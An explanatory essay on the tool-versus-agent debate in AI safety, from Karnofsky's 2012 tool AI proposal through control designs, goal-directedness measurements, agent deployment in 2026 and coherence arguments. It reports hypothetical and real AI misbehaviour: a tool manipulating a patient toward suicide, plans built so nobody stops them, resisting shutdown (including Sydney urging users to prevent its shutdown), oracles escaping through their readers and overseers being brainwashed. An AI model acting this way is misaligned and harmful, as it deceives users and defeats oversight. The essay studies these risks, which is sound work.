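# Will superhuman AI systems be goal-directed agents, or can they stay safe tools?

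## What separates a tool from an agent

A tool AI computes answers or plans and shows them to people, who decide what to do. An agent AI chooses actions and carries them out itself. The distinction became prominent in the debate about AI risk in 2011 and 2012, when a charity analyst asked why researchers assumed that superhuman AI would have to be an agent. Superhuman AI here means a system more capable than the best humans across most intellectual work.

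Tools and agents differ in their degree of goal-directedness, which is a disposition to bring about certain outcomes and to find another route when something blocks the first. This difference affects whether people could correct a superhuman system that is misaligned, meaning that it pursues something other than what its developers or users intended. If the system works toward an outcome in the world, switching it off or retraining it would interfere with that outcome, and a capable enough system might act to stop people from doing so. It might also gather money, computing power or influence, which researchers call instrumental goals because they help with almost any outcome. A system that only displays answers would have no outcome to defend, and its users could discard a bad answer.

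### Karnofsky's proposal

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the case for tools in a critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group that hoped to build "Friendly" AI agents with goals safe for humanity. Karnofsky (2012), in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, took Google Maps as the model. The program considers many routes, scores each on things like distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route changes the settings and gets another. Nothing in the program gains from tricking the driver, because it has no overall quantity to maximize through the driver's behaviour. Karnofsky described the difference from an agent as a difference between two sets of instructions:

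- **Tool:** using a fixed data set D, find the action A that would give some parameter P its highest value. Then show people A, the results it would probably produce along the way, and other actions that score well.
- **Agent:** find A in the same way. Then carry it out.

A tool and an agent perform the same calculation. Karnofsky argued that wherever programmers can isolate that calculation as a separate step, which he thought was nearly always possible, they can have the program display the result instead of acting on it. Watson, the IBM system that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could just as well list its candidate answers with a score beside each. He also suspected, without much confidence, that intelligence consists of considering actions and scoring them before taking any. He concluded that tool mode should be the default picture of advanced AI, but later revised this view.

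He anticipated the objection that a system must act to collect data, and replied that a tool takes its data D as given and can recommend collecting more. He also anticipated the objection that powerful AI will come from programs rewriting themselves, and replied that a tool could go through a set number of rounds of improvement and come out as a better tool.

### What Google Maps leaves out

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, replied the same year, in part to the claim about ordinary software. He argued that people notice the programs that interact with them, but most code runs without human approval: computers reallocate memory, cars adjust their fuel mix, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. Programmers leave the human out when human advice would take too much time or effort to get, or would add too little.

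His larger objection was that "show people a plan" is easy to say but describes an unsolved programming problem. A tool that handled every question the way Google Maps handles directions would need four parts that nobody knew how to build.

A superhuman planning tool would have to grasp what the user wants. A driver supplies a destination, and time and distance cover most of the rest, but a person asking how to end a war leaves nearly everything unsaid. The tool would also have to predict the consequences of actions across the whole world, including how people respond, and plan without checking every possibility. Yudkowsky's example was the Rubik's Cube, where a program can work out exactly what any sequence of moves does. Even so, researchers needed about 15 years to prove that some position requires 20 moves, and another 15 to find a method that solves every position in 20 or fewer. On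 harder problems, a planner will find a good answer but miss the best one, and which good answer it finds will depend on its search method as well as the user's wishes.

The last part is explanation. The true explanation for why the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move is a tree of billions of possible continuations. People may also be unable to check an AI system's explanation of why a certain DNA sequence will yield a protein that cures cancer.

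Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter to show how these parts could combine badly. A patient asks a program for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The ordinary treatment costs $1,000 and works nine times in ten. The program finds a higher-scoring reply, which tells the patient that they will die soon whatever they do and that this forecast is 99.999% reliable. The program predicts that the patient will believe this and commit suicide, which would certainly end the disease, cost nothing, and make the forecast true. Other scoring rules have different faults. If replies are scored by how good the outcome is, a useful falsehood beats the truth. If they are scored by how happy the patient becomes, replies that persuade the patient to take drugs score well.

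Whether this refutes Karnofsky depends on an ambiguity in the predicting step, which a commenter on his text pointed out. The program could calculate what would happen if people carried out action A, or what would happen if it put A on the screen. The deadly reply gets the top score only under the second calculation, because only that one counts the reader's reactions toward the score. Karnofsky plainly meant the first. But the explaining step makes it hard to keep the reader out. When Yudkowsky tried to spell out "describe the consequences to the user" as something a machine could compute, he arrived at choosing the explanation that brings the user's beliefs closest to the truth, which already makes those beliefs a target for the program.

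Stuart Armstrong, an Oxford researcher, examined the same problem in *Tools versus agents* (2012). The most effective plan for a large aim, such as curing all diseases, will usually read like a list of emails to send, laboratories to fund and commands to type, so people must judge it by the tool's summary. Armstrong concluded that the ability to summarise is "nearly the entirety of the problem". If a good summary is one that people will later agree was good, then a plan that changes people's minds until they agree meets the standard. People also cannot pick the best summaries by inspection, because they do not know the details behind them. They can only test the tool on small problems and hope that it stays accurate on larger ones.

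Armstrong also argued that a tool will give a low rank to any plan it predicts people will abandon halfway, because such a plan achieves little. The plans left at the top are those that nobody will want to stop until it is too late. One commenter drew a more hopeful conclusion from the same premise, that plans to kill everyone would drop off the list because no operator would accept them. Another thought Karnofsky had in mind a more modest system whose reasoning engineers could read. That reply fits the software Karnofsky described, but it makes a tool's safety depend on people being able to follow its reasoning.

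### Turning a tool into an agent

Two years later, Armstrong (2014) described in *Tools want to become agents* how a tool could become an agent. In his scenario, the tool's owner asks it for the best plan to reach some goal with the resources the owner has. Those resources include money, energy, social influence and the AI itself, which is probably the most effective of them. Armstrong inferred that for almost any goal, the best plan is to make the tool into an agent with that goal, and that this plan gets better as the AI gets smarter. This step need not be explicit in the plan. The plan might copy the software into another program as a side effect, or ensure that people keep coming back for advice and always follow it.

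A commenter objected that a tool told to do a finite task and then stop would have no reason to create an agent. Armstrong answered that "suggest a plan and stop" limits what the tool does, but not what the plan contains. He granted that he had shown the effect only in a toy case, and that working out how far it applies to real systems would be a much longer project. The argument also requires a person to accept the plan. If the tool summarizes its plan honestly, the argument shows that tools will often recommend agents, but people can still refuse.

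A tool leaves decisions to its user, but a few lines of code can hand those decisions to the software. Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who co-founded Skype, raised this problem with Karnofsky in the emails where the Google Maps comparison first took shape (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). Karnofsky had sketched his system as two lines of code that predict the result of a hypothetical action and print the prediction. Tallinn replied that anyone could connect it to a trivial "master" program that asks for the best action, carries it out and asks again. In his example, the program requests the best data to send over the internet in order to remove oxygen from the atmosphere. Karnofsky agreed that the predictor would be enormously dangerous, but he worried more about a person using it to gain control of the world.

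### Designs in between

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described four types of AI, which he called oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed another design the same year, the approval-directed agent. The sovereign is an unrestricted agent, and each of the other designs gives up something it could do.

| Design | What it does | What it removes | What risk remains |
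|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Computes and displays; its designers build in no goal | A motive to deceive or resist | Powerful search may turn up harmful plans, and people may follow them |
| Oracle | Answers questions and does nothing else | Direct action in the world | Answers can manipulate, and owners can misuse them |
| Genie | Carries out one command, then waits for another | Open-ended projects of its own | It may do harm before anyone can correct a badly worded command |
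| Sovereign | Pursues long-range aims without waiting for orders | Delays from human supervision | Safety depends on its aims being right |
| Approval-directed agent | Takes the action its overseer would rate highest | Pursuit of an outcome regardless of the overseer's judgment | The overseer may rate a bad action highly |

An oracle may be a tool with no goals or a full agent that can affect the world only through its answers, according to the summary of Bostrom's chapter in *Superintelligence 15* (Grace, 2014). Karnofsky rejected the second kind, which he saw as a hostile mind in a box. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examined ways of controlling an oracle and found that even an AI that only answers questions presents considerable difficulties. Bostrom thought an oracle with the wrong goals might still be useful, but somebody has to ask it questions and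 read its answers, and it could affect the world through that person.

He thought a genie more dangerous. If its owners plan to confine it tightly, they may as well remove its ability to act and ask it for blueprints. The line between a genie and a sovereign is thin, since one command can take years to carry out, and any of the four types could more or less do the work of the others. Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, proposed sorting them along two scales: how goal-directed a system is, and how much control people keep over what it does. Systems that people control less are usually more goal-directed, because they have to direct themselves. But a system can be low on both scales. Grace imagined a program that reads scientific papers and writes popular books indefinitely, without supervision or any outcome it works toward.

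She also doubted that oversight would always help. A genie could describe its plan before acting, but a description of a whole future has to leave out nearly everything. If the genie has misunderstood what its owner values, it will not know which details to mention.

Christiano's proposal addresses this by changing what the system maximizes. Call the overseer Hugh and the machine Arthur. A goal-directed Arthur would choose the action whose expected *outcome* scores highest. An approval-directed Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each *action* after long consideration, and takes the one with the highest expected rating. In chess, it would play the move Hugh would rate highest, even when a better one exists. This limits performance, since Arthur can do no better than the weaker judge, whether that is Hugh or Arthur itself. But mistakes in the set-up should do less damage. If Hugh is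 apathetic and rates carelessly, Arthur behaves listlessly and somebody notices, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong goal would have reason to hide the error.

Hugh must still choose his ratings carefully. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives the best action a 1 and every other action a 0, then crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour only 0.01, so Arthur drives onto the bridge. If Hugh would give the detour 0.995 even when the bridge is sound, Arthur takes the detour. Critics of the design noted a deeper problem, which is that a search over enough possible actions will find some whose descriptions mislead Hugh, or even brainwash him. Arthur might also pursue goals internally while working out what Hugh would say.

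### What counts as goal-directed

Bostrom defined a tool as a system "not designed to exhibit goal-directed behaviour", as quoted by a reader in the discussion of *Superintelligence 16: Tool AIs*. This definition concerns what designers intend, but a system could turn out to be goal-directed anyway, so we need a test to tell whether it is.

In economics, a utility function gives each possible outcome a number for how good it is, and an expected-utility maximizer always picks the action with the highest probability-weighted utility. Any behaviour, including that of Google Maps, fits some utility function, so if we called a system goal-directed whenever a utility function describes its behaviour, every system would count.

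In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (2018), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah looked for the difference in what a system does when circumstances change. He compared two programs that play perfect noughts and crosses. One works out its moves from the rules, searching ahead for the move that leaves it best off against the opponent's best replies. The other looks up each position in an enormous table. Their games are indistinguishable. If the rules are reversed so that three in a row loses, the searching program still plays perfectly, but the table program loses to any competent opponent. Saying that the table program has the goal of following its table doesn't help us predict anything new.

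On this view, calling a system goal-directed means predicting that in a new situation it will do whatever best serves its goal. Much of the argument for AI risk depends on this prediction. For example, researchers expect a coffee-fetching robot to resist being switched off, though nobody trained it to, because it cannot fetch coffee when it is off. Shah conceded that he had no theory of which goals count. He also warned that people sometimes say a system pursues a goal only because they have no better account of how it works, and that this is a poor reason to predict that the system will seize power.

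Many systems fall between a lookup table and a perfect maximizer. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) describes a progression that starts with a thermostat. The thermostat first gets a better rule for adjusting the heat, then control of the windows. A much more agentic version would buy research, influence the local culture and build a mining empire to keep the room at 68 degrees. No physical system can be a perfect maximizer, because choosing the best action every time takes more computation than anything can perform. Grace calls everything short of that a pseudo-agent, including humans. A machine made of a vast number of if-then reflexes, for example, could keep a house tidy without ever looking for a new way to do it.

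Everitt, Shah and others tried to put a number on this for language models, the systems behind chatbots. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, defined goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. The definition separates effort from skill:

$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{\text{actual score}-\text{score of random actions}}{\text{score with full use of its abilities}-\text{score of random actions}}$$

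All three scores are averages over many trials. A goal-directedness of 1 means the model does as well as its abilities allow, and 0 means it does no better than chance. Suppose a model must build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Random choices average 15 cm, the model's measuring skill would allow 17 cm, and its towers average 16.2 cm. Its goal-directedness is (16.2 − 15) / (17 − 15), or 0.6.

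The experiments took place in a simulated world of three to five blocks. To learn a block's height, a model had to request measurements with random errors of about 10%, which it could repeat without limit. The researchers first tested each skill separately, such as estimating one block's height. They used those results to simulate how well the model would do on a larger task if it fully used the same skill. The larger tasks included choosing the tallest pair of blocks and building two towers of nearly equal height. Some versions added random slips and irrelevant Wikipedia text.

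Most of the eight models fell short of full goal-directedness, and none clearly reached it on tasks that required gathering information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was one step in a larger job than when it was the whole job. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one only once. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat. The models ranked roughly the same across tasks, which suggests that the goal-directedness score captures a real trait.

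Everitt and colleagues ran these tests in March and April 2025 on models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which were far weaker than the agents of late 2026. They left out models trained to reason at length, which kept inventing the simulator's responses. They also measured only how models pursued a goal stated in the prompt, so a low score does not rule out other goals from training.

A later paper, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), tested how an agent responded to changes in its surroundings and whether information about its goal could be read from its internal activity. The agent coped with changes that left the task equally hard and with tasks that required an intermediate goal. But irrelevant cues that looked like goals affected it, whereas Shah's perfect player would have ignored them.

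None of these measurements settles where superhuman AI will fall on the scale. Grace listed three reasons to expect it to be goal-directed:

1. Goal-directed behaviour is likely to be valuable, economically and otherwise, so people will have cause to build systems that show it.
2. Machine learning may produce goal-directed systems even where developers do not intend to create them.
3. Coherence arguments, which say that inconsistent choices defeat a system's own ends, may imply that a somewhat goal-directed system will become more so over time.

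## Will people build agents because they are worth more?

Gwern Branwen, an independent researcher, argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that Karnofsky's tools would lose to agents in any competitive market, because agents do more useful work than tools and also become more intelligent. Anyone who kept to tools for safety would fall behind on both counts.

### Gwern's two steps

The first step concerns the cost of waiting for people. Suppose a human overseer accounts for half the time that a trading firm needs for each decision. Even if the software became instantaneous, the firm could trade only twice as fast as it does now, and a rival without an overseer would get to every deal first. Engineers call the general rule Amdahl's law. If human approval takes a share $h$ of the time, and the rest of the process becomes $s$ times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor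 of

$$\frac{1}{h+(1-h)/s}$$

which can never exceed $1/h$. So the better the AI gets, the more a firm gains by removing the person. Gwern added that overseers lose their skills as the software takes over, until they introduce more errors than they correct.

The argument is strongest where a system makes many quick decisions. A person who takes a day to approve a two-year drug trial barely delays it.

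The second step concerns intelligence. A tool learns from whatever data people have collected, while an agent can choose the data, experiments and computations it will learn most from. In a standard toy problem, a program must find the point on a line where the correct label changes from "no" to "yes". With random examples, it needs about 1,000 to locate the point to within a thousandth of the line's length. If it can choose its examples, it needs about ten, because it can test the middle of the remaining stretch each time.

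Gwern's example from AI is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. It first learned to predict the moves in records of human games, which brought it to a professional level. It became superhuman only by playing against itself, which let it explore tactics and positions that weren't in those records.

Gwern also gave a short proof that agents can always match tools. An agent can choose to do nothing except answer questions, so it does as well as a tool where acting is useless and better where acting helps. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when to hold back. It also relies on a very broad meaning of "action", which includes a network selecting which parts of its input to focus on. Every modern language model does this. A system can be an agent in that sense without having any outcome in the world that it would defend against its users.

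### Carlsmith on incentives

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, asked whether people would have reason to build the kind of agent most likely to seek power. The systems he described outperform the best humans at work such as science, hacking or military strategy. They also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could do with more power over people and the world, which Carlsmith called strategic awareness.

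Carlsmith thought the main incentive was usefulness, because running a company or a series of experiments involves this kind of planning. But people might build systems that plan even for jobs that don't need planning, if the cheapest method is to train one general planner and adapt it to each job. He compared this to a world where flammable wood is the cheapest material for tables, so customers who just want tables get flammable ones. Planning might also emerge in a sophisticated system without anyone intending it.

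Carlsmith also listed reasons for doubt. Translating a text or classifying a protein doesn't seem to require strategic awareness, specialized systems may need less of it, and fear of the risks could lead developers to build other kinds of systems. He also thought that people had often been wrong to predict that AI would need an ability because humans use it for the same task. He would be substantially reassured if other kinds of systems turned out to be just as useful.

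### Barak's forklift

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, accepted that people would build agents but disagreed about where their intelligence would come from. In *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"*, Barak (2023) pointed out that he could outlift a champion strongwoman if he drove a forklift. An agent could similarly draw its intelligence from a language model. Most of the model's ability comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, when it learns to predict human-made text and other data. Barak put pretraining at 99.9% of the computation behind a model like GPT-3.5, which is then lightly adapted to make it a useful chatbot. He expected this to continue, because a model can learn from existing data trillions of times but cannot act and wait for a result that often. He also inferred that if many agents rely on the same predictive models, many competing agents are more likely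 than a single dominant one, though this might not be safer.

This is a good reply to Gwern's second step, since it gives a reason why the most intelligent part of a system need not be an agent. It does little to answer his first step. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, answered that people can very easily turn a predictor into an agent and that competition pushes them to do it. Barak's 99.9% figure is also out of date. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it reported using reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) at the scale of pretraining.

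### Comprehensive AI Services

In 2019, the Oxford researcher Eric Drexler proposed Comprehensive AI Services as an alternative to a single superhuman agent. Each service performs a bounded task with bounded resources, and together the services can eventually do anything a human can. In *Book Review* (2019), the blogger Scott Alexander illustrated the idea with a superhuman Google Translate, which would handle puns across hundreds of languages but would still only translate. Other services would design rockets or plan election campaigns. Humans already use separate machines to travel, lift and fight, whereas evolution had to fit all three abilities into one body.

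Some services might be agents, but Drexler did not expect any to pursue lasting goals of its own. Developers would train each one to do its immediate task well, without rewarding it for results years later. Services could also compete with and criticize one another, so the whole collection need not behave like an expected-utility maximizer. He saw little demand for an all-purpose agent if services could do the same jobs as well or better. Services could also develop better AI, each handling part of the research while people put the results to use. Drexler assumed somebody would eventually build a dangerous agent anyway. He hoped people would have superhuman services by then to help detect and contain it.

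Carlsmith gave an example of how services could together form an agent. One system predicts how a plan would affect a company's earnings. Another generates plans that the first one rates highly, a third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find each plan legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the chosen plan into jobs for other systems. The combined system makes plans to maximize earnings, even though none of its parts has that goal.

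Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) that Drexler faced a dilemma, because powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. Much intellectual work doesn't divide neatly. To write his comments, for example, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he could not see how separate services for understanding and writing would share that job. Combining services for new tasks would also require an overseer with broad knowledge and the ability to carry out long plans. If the overseer had a goal, it could use all the other services to pursue it. Ngo did agree that services would probably replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before any single system could do everything.

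Alexander asked how services would handle problems with few past examples, such as planning a defence against nuclear attack. Drexler answered that a system with general knowledge and the ability to learn quickly can still be a service. Alexander also wondered whether agents would be easier to train, since developers could let them practise in simulated worlds as AlphaGo practised Go. He expected pressure to build agents eventually because they would be more effective, but came to no firm conclusion.

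Drexler returned to his account in 2023, after language models had surprised him. He had imagined many specialized systems, but a single language model could translate, write and program. This undercut his argument that a general agent would be too complex to build, and he thought people were likely to build some. But language models had acquired broad knowledge without acting in the world, as his account allowed. He still knew of no persuasive argument that one powerful agent was worth more than a group of systems with limited tasks. A reader suggested that an agent that can make money with almost no supervision is enormously valuable to its owner, even if services could do all the productive work in the economy.

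### The turn to agents

On 23 March 2023, less than four months after releasing ChatGPT, OpenAI announced plugins that let ChatGPT run code and use other companies' services. On 22 October 2024 Anthropic released a test version of "computer use", which allowed its model Claude to read a screen, move the cursor and type. OpenAI followed on 23 January 2025 with Operator, an agent that used its own web browser to do chores such as ordering groceries. Operator handed control back to the user for logins and payment details.

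Developers described their long-term aims in similar terms. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defined "powerful AI" partly as AI that can work on tasks alone for days or weeks, as a capable employee would. He repeated the definition in *The Adolescence of Technology*.

In 2026 the companies handed much more of their own work to AI. In a September post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised the work, and the estimate relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models. At OpenAI, many employees connected ChatGPT to the company's messaging system, where it could ask their coworkers for help. In an August post quoted by Willison (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that people dislike getting such requests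 from a colleague's ChatGPT even when they would happily help the colleague.

This evidence supports the first step in Gwern's argument, since companies built agents as soon as they could and quickly came to rely on them. It does less to settle the dispute with Drexler, because an agent that accepts a research task, finishes it and stops is also a service in Drexler's sense, even if the task takes thousands of actions.

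### Mathematics as a test case

Mathematicians can get new results from AI without using it as an agent. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 that it had given to an unreleased model. Most of the problems needed only a single prompt, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that each result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computation on average, which rules out a swarm of thousands of agents. People were more involved in an earlier set of proofs. According to OpenAI's *First Proof submissions*, staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a promising strategy, and for some problems they chose the best of several attempts.

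By October, people were guiding the model less, but they were still using it as the kind of tool Karnofsky had imagined. The results are strong evidence that a system can do original intellectual work without acting in the outside world.

Mathematics is unusually well suited to this arrangement because computers can check the answers. About 45% of the papers came with code for such a check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026). Lean is a program that verifies every step of a proof written in formal code. AI can also translate proofs into this code. The model behind ten earlier results formalized them itself, as Mowshowitz reported in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* (2026). People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the question they asked, but this is usually far easier than checking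 a long proof.

No such program exists for a plan to end a war or cure a disease. People would depend on the AI's summary of the plan, which was Armstrong's worry about tools. Even in mathematics, a correct proof is less useful to people who don't understand it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), expected mathematicians to find many new uses for the ideas in the 372 results if they understood them. He noted that people could also leave the understanding and the applications to AI, which would give up much of the control that a tool is supposed to preserve.

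Agents do mathematics too. On 2 December 2026 Google DeepMind posted two number theory papers by a team of AI agents guided by the mathematician Carlo Pagano. One proves a case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions about the statistics of objects called class groups. The two companies worked on different problems, so we can't tell from their results which method is better.

We also can't tell from a single prompt what happens inside the model. A system that people use as a tool could still be goal-directed while it works on an answer. Over three hours of computation, the model might set intermediate aims, try several approaches and abandon the ones that fail. Leech and colleagues found that OpenAI published its prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the results. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (2026),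 complained that the company had disclosed neither its procedure nor the model's architecture.

### The case that people will keep control

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that competition will eliminate human control of AI. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity, which took decades to transform industry because factories had to reorganize around it. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI. Besides approving each action, companies can audit a system, restrict what it can access, or install circuit breakers that halt it when something goes wrong. This answers Gwern's trading example, because a firm can limit its software's losses without approving every trade. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that careless automation can hurt a company in the market. Uber and Cruise both stopped developing their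 own robotaxis after serious accidents, while Waymo, which had a better safety record, expanded.

Anthropic reports that the share of its research led by Claude rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months, which is some evidence against this forecast's prediction of slow change. But few organizations would be as eager to adopt AI as an AI company, and Anthropic's staff still supervised the work.

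Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, is optimistic for a different reason. He wants to build agents and make them safe through their objectives. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) describes his design for a system that uses a model of the world to predict the effects of possible actions, then picks the actions that best meet its objectives. He left Meta in late 2025 to start a company that develops AI based on models of the world. In his design, engineers would permanently fix some objectives, which he calls guardrails. A household robot, for example, might have one against swinging a knife when people are nearby. Because the design is deliberately goal-directed, it gives up the protection that Karnofsky saw in tools. Its safety depends on whether engineers can write guardrails that still work in situations they did not foresee.

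### How the 2012 forecast fared

Karnofsky changed his mind about AI risk before any of these products existed. He had guessed that experts had strong reasons not to worry, and he thought the difference between tools and agents was a good candidate for one. After getting to know AI researchers better, Karnofsky (2016), in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, concluded that no established field had the relevant expertise. He became an advocate of funding work on the risks. He had changed his view of the experts, but he did not say that tool AI was impossible.

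West (April 2023) asked which side had been right in *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* JP Addison, a commenter, thought both sides had been fairly wrong, since AI had become far more general than the advocates of tools expected but, to his surprise, showed very little agency. Another commenter doubted that it showed so little agency and pointed to Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot that had urged users to prevent its shutdown. Kokotajlo thought AI was clearly heading toward agents. He said he would count himself very wrong if, five years later, the leading systems still could not take long series of actions on their own or keep learning as they worked, unless people had deliberately held them back.

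Karnofsky's five years run until April 2028, but agents were already carrying out long projects by late 2026. His picture of tool AI was wrong about what companies would build by default, but the October mathematics results support his claim that very capable AI could work in tool mode. Companies now offer the same models as both tools and agents, so a model can answer a question for one user and operate a computer for another.

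## Does solving hard problems require pursuing goals?

There are two arguments that very capable systems will pursue goals even if their developers intend them to be tools. The argument from coherence is that inconsistent choices waste money and effort, so a capable system should come to act as if it were maximizing a utility function. The argument from difficulty is that nothing can solve the hardest problems without working around obstacles to reach a result. People often conflate the two, but they have different weaknesses.

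### The money pump

Suppose a system prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay $1 to swap an item for one it prefers. It starts with A and $10, and a trader makes it three offers.

| Offer | Preference that makes it accept | Item held afterwards | Money left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap A for C | C over A | C | $9 |
| Swap C for B | B over C | B | $8 |
| Swap B for A | A over B | A | $7 |

The system now has its original item and $3 less, and the trader can repeat the trades, a process philosophers call a money pump.

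Coherence theorems describe the preferences that an expected-utility maximizer must have. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, has four conditions. Preferences must not run in circles, and any two options must be comparable, which is called completeness. The other two conditions concern gambles. A system's choices maximize expected utility for some utility function if and only if its preferences meet all four conditions.

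The argument from coherence to dangerous AI has four steps:

1. Unless a system maximizes expected utility, it is liable to make choices that leave it worse off by its own standards.
2. A superhuman system will not make such choices, or at least none that people could notice, because it would notice them first.
3. A superhuman system will therefore look to us like an expected-utility maximizer.
4. Expected-utility maximizers pursue goals, so they will gather resources and resist being switched off.

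### A robot that maximizes utility by twitching

Rohin Shah rejected the inference from maximizing utility to pursuing goals. His counterexample was a robot that does nothing but twitch. Let $h$ be the history of the world so far and $a$ the robot's next action, and define its utility as

$$U(h,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the robot's program produces } a \text{ after } h\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

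The robot scores 1 at every moment, and any other behaviour would score less. It maximizes its score perfectly without pursuing any goal, and might consist of a random number generator wired to some motors. If it breaks down, a similar function can assign the maximum score to breaking down at that exact moment. By contrast, a robot that maximized the total number of times it twitched over its lifetime might well gather spare parts and resist being switched off.

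The trick works because the function scores whole histories, including the robot's own actions. If it scored only snapshots of the world, such as how much money the system has, then paying to trade in a circle would count as a loss. But the theorem allows either kind of function, and Shah saw no reason to assume that an AI system would have preferences about snapshots. He also pointed out that in a world without uncertainty, the theorem requires little more than that preferences aren't circular, which seems too weak an assumption to show that AI will take over the world.

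One critic replied that training would remove such strange preferences. If developers grade a system on its results, going in circles earns a low grade, and the trained system will have something closer to a ranking of outcomes. This is plausible, but then the grading produces the goals, and the theorem adds little to the argument. Shah himself thought people would probably build goal-directed systems, and denied only that mathematics proves it.

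### Losing nothing without a utility function

The philosopher Elliott Thornley disputed the argument's first step. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not address exploitation, so a separate argument has to show that violating each condition leaves a system worse off. Thornley argued that no such argument succeeds for the completeness condition.

In his example, a person choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album might prefer neither. If they were exactly indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it. If the dollar makes no difference, they don't rank the two at all, and no utility function fits their preferences.

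A trader might try to exploit this. The person trades the egg and a dollar for the album, which they don't consider worse, and then trades the album for the egg alone, losing a dollar overall. Thornley's remedy is a rule against choosing anything worse than an option already turned down. The person has turned down the egg and the dollar, so they keep the album rather than accept the egg alone.

Thornley showed that this rule protects a system from every money pump of this kind without making it act against its preferences. His proof assumes that the system's strict preferences aren't circular, that it knows which trades are coming, and that it can reason backwards from them. The most careful money pumps for the other three conditions assume completeness, so they don't work against such a system either. A very capable system could therefore avoid these losses without being an expected-utility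 maximizer, though this doesn't establish whether training would produce such a system.

### From weak goals to strong ones

Coherence could still make goal-directed behaviour more likely without guaranteeing it. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) argued that Shah had considered only what outside observers can rule out. She compared two couples sitting in parked cars, one happy to be there and the other arguing about whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. The cars look the same, but the second will probably drive off once the couple resolves the argument. Likewise, a robot that twitches because of conflicting urges may change if it can notice and correct the conflict.

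Her more realistic example was an assistant that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for something worse than the original membership. If the assistant simply prefers more money and better memberships, it has reason to change how it weighs them, even though an observer could invent a utility function that its behaviour maximizes. Its makers also have reason to change this, and more consistent assistants may drive it out of the market.

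Grace expected such corrections to be small. A system that treats a red ball as worth anything from 10 to 15 blue ones will probably settle on a figure like 12, and it will not suddenly start to value some exact sequence of balls. It would then pursue much the same aims with less wasted effort, so it would be more goal-directed.

She did not know how strong this pressure is, and observed that humans are still inconsistent after hundreds of thousands of years. In 2022 she added that an attempt to correct inconsistent preferences can fail. Suppose a system prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. If it tries to fix this by valuing oranges and pears equally, its preferences are still circular.

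Richard Ngo objected that nobody knows what it means for a real system to have a utility function inside it. He compared utility to "health points" in video games, where a character dies when its points reach zero. People also die if they suffer enough damage, and a points system might help doctors decide whom to treat first. But an engineer who tried to build an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would learn nothing about how livers work. Ngo thought that people who reason about AI design in terms of utilities make the same mistake.

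In the discussion that followed, Shah and Grace agreed on most of this. Shah accepted that a system with weak goals might develop stronger ones, though neither knew how readily this would happen. He had been disputing the step from "intelligent" to "has goals at all". Grace thought the pressure probably doesn't exist for a system with no goals. So the coherence argument gives little reason to think a tool without goals will acquire them by becoming smarter.

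### Are plans dangerous whoever carries them out?

According to the argument from difficulty, an AI would have to pursue goals to solve hard problems. Ngo and Yudkowsky debated this argument online in September 2021. Ngo suggested that an AI could understand the world much better than people do while being less of an agent. Humans evolved by surviving and competing with one another, which helps explain why they seek power. Seeking power would have been of little use to a system trained to prove theorems or answer questions.

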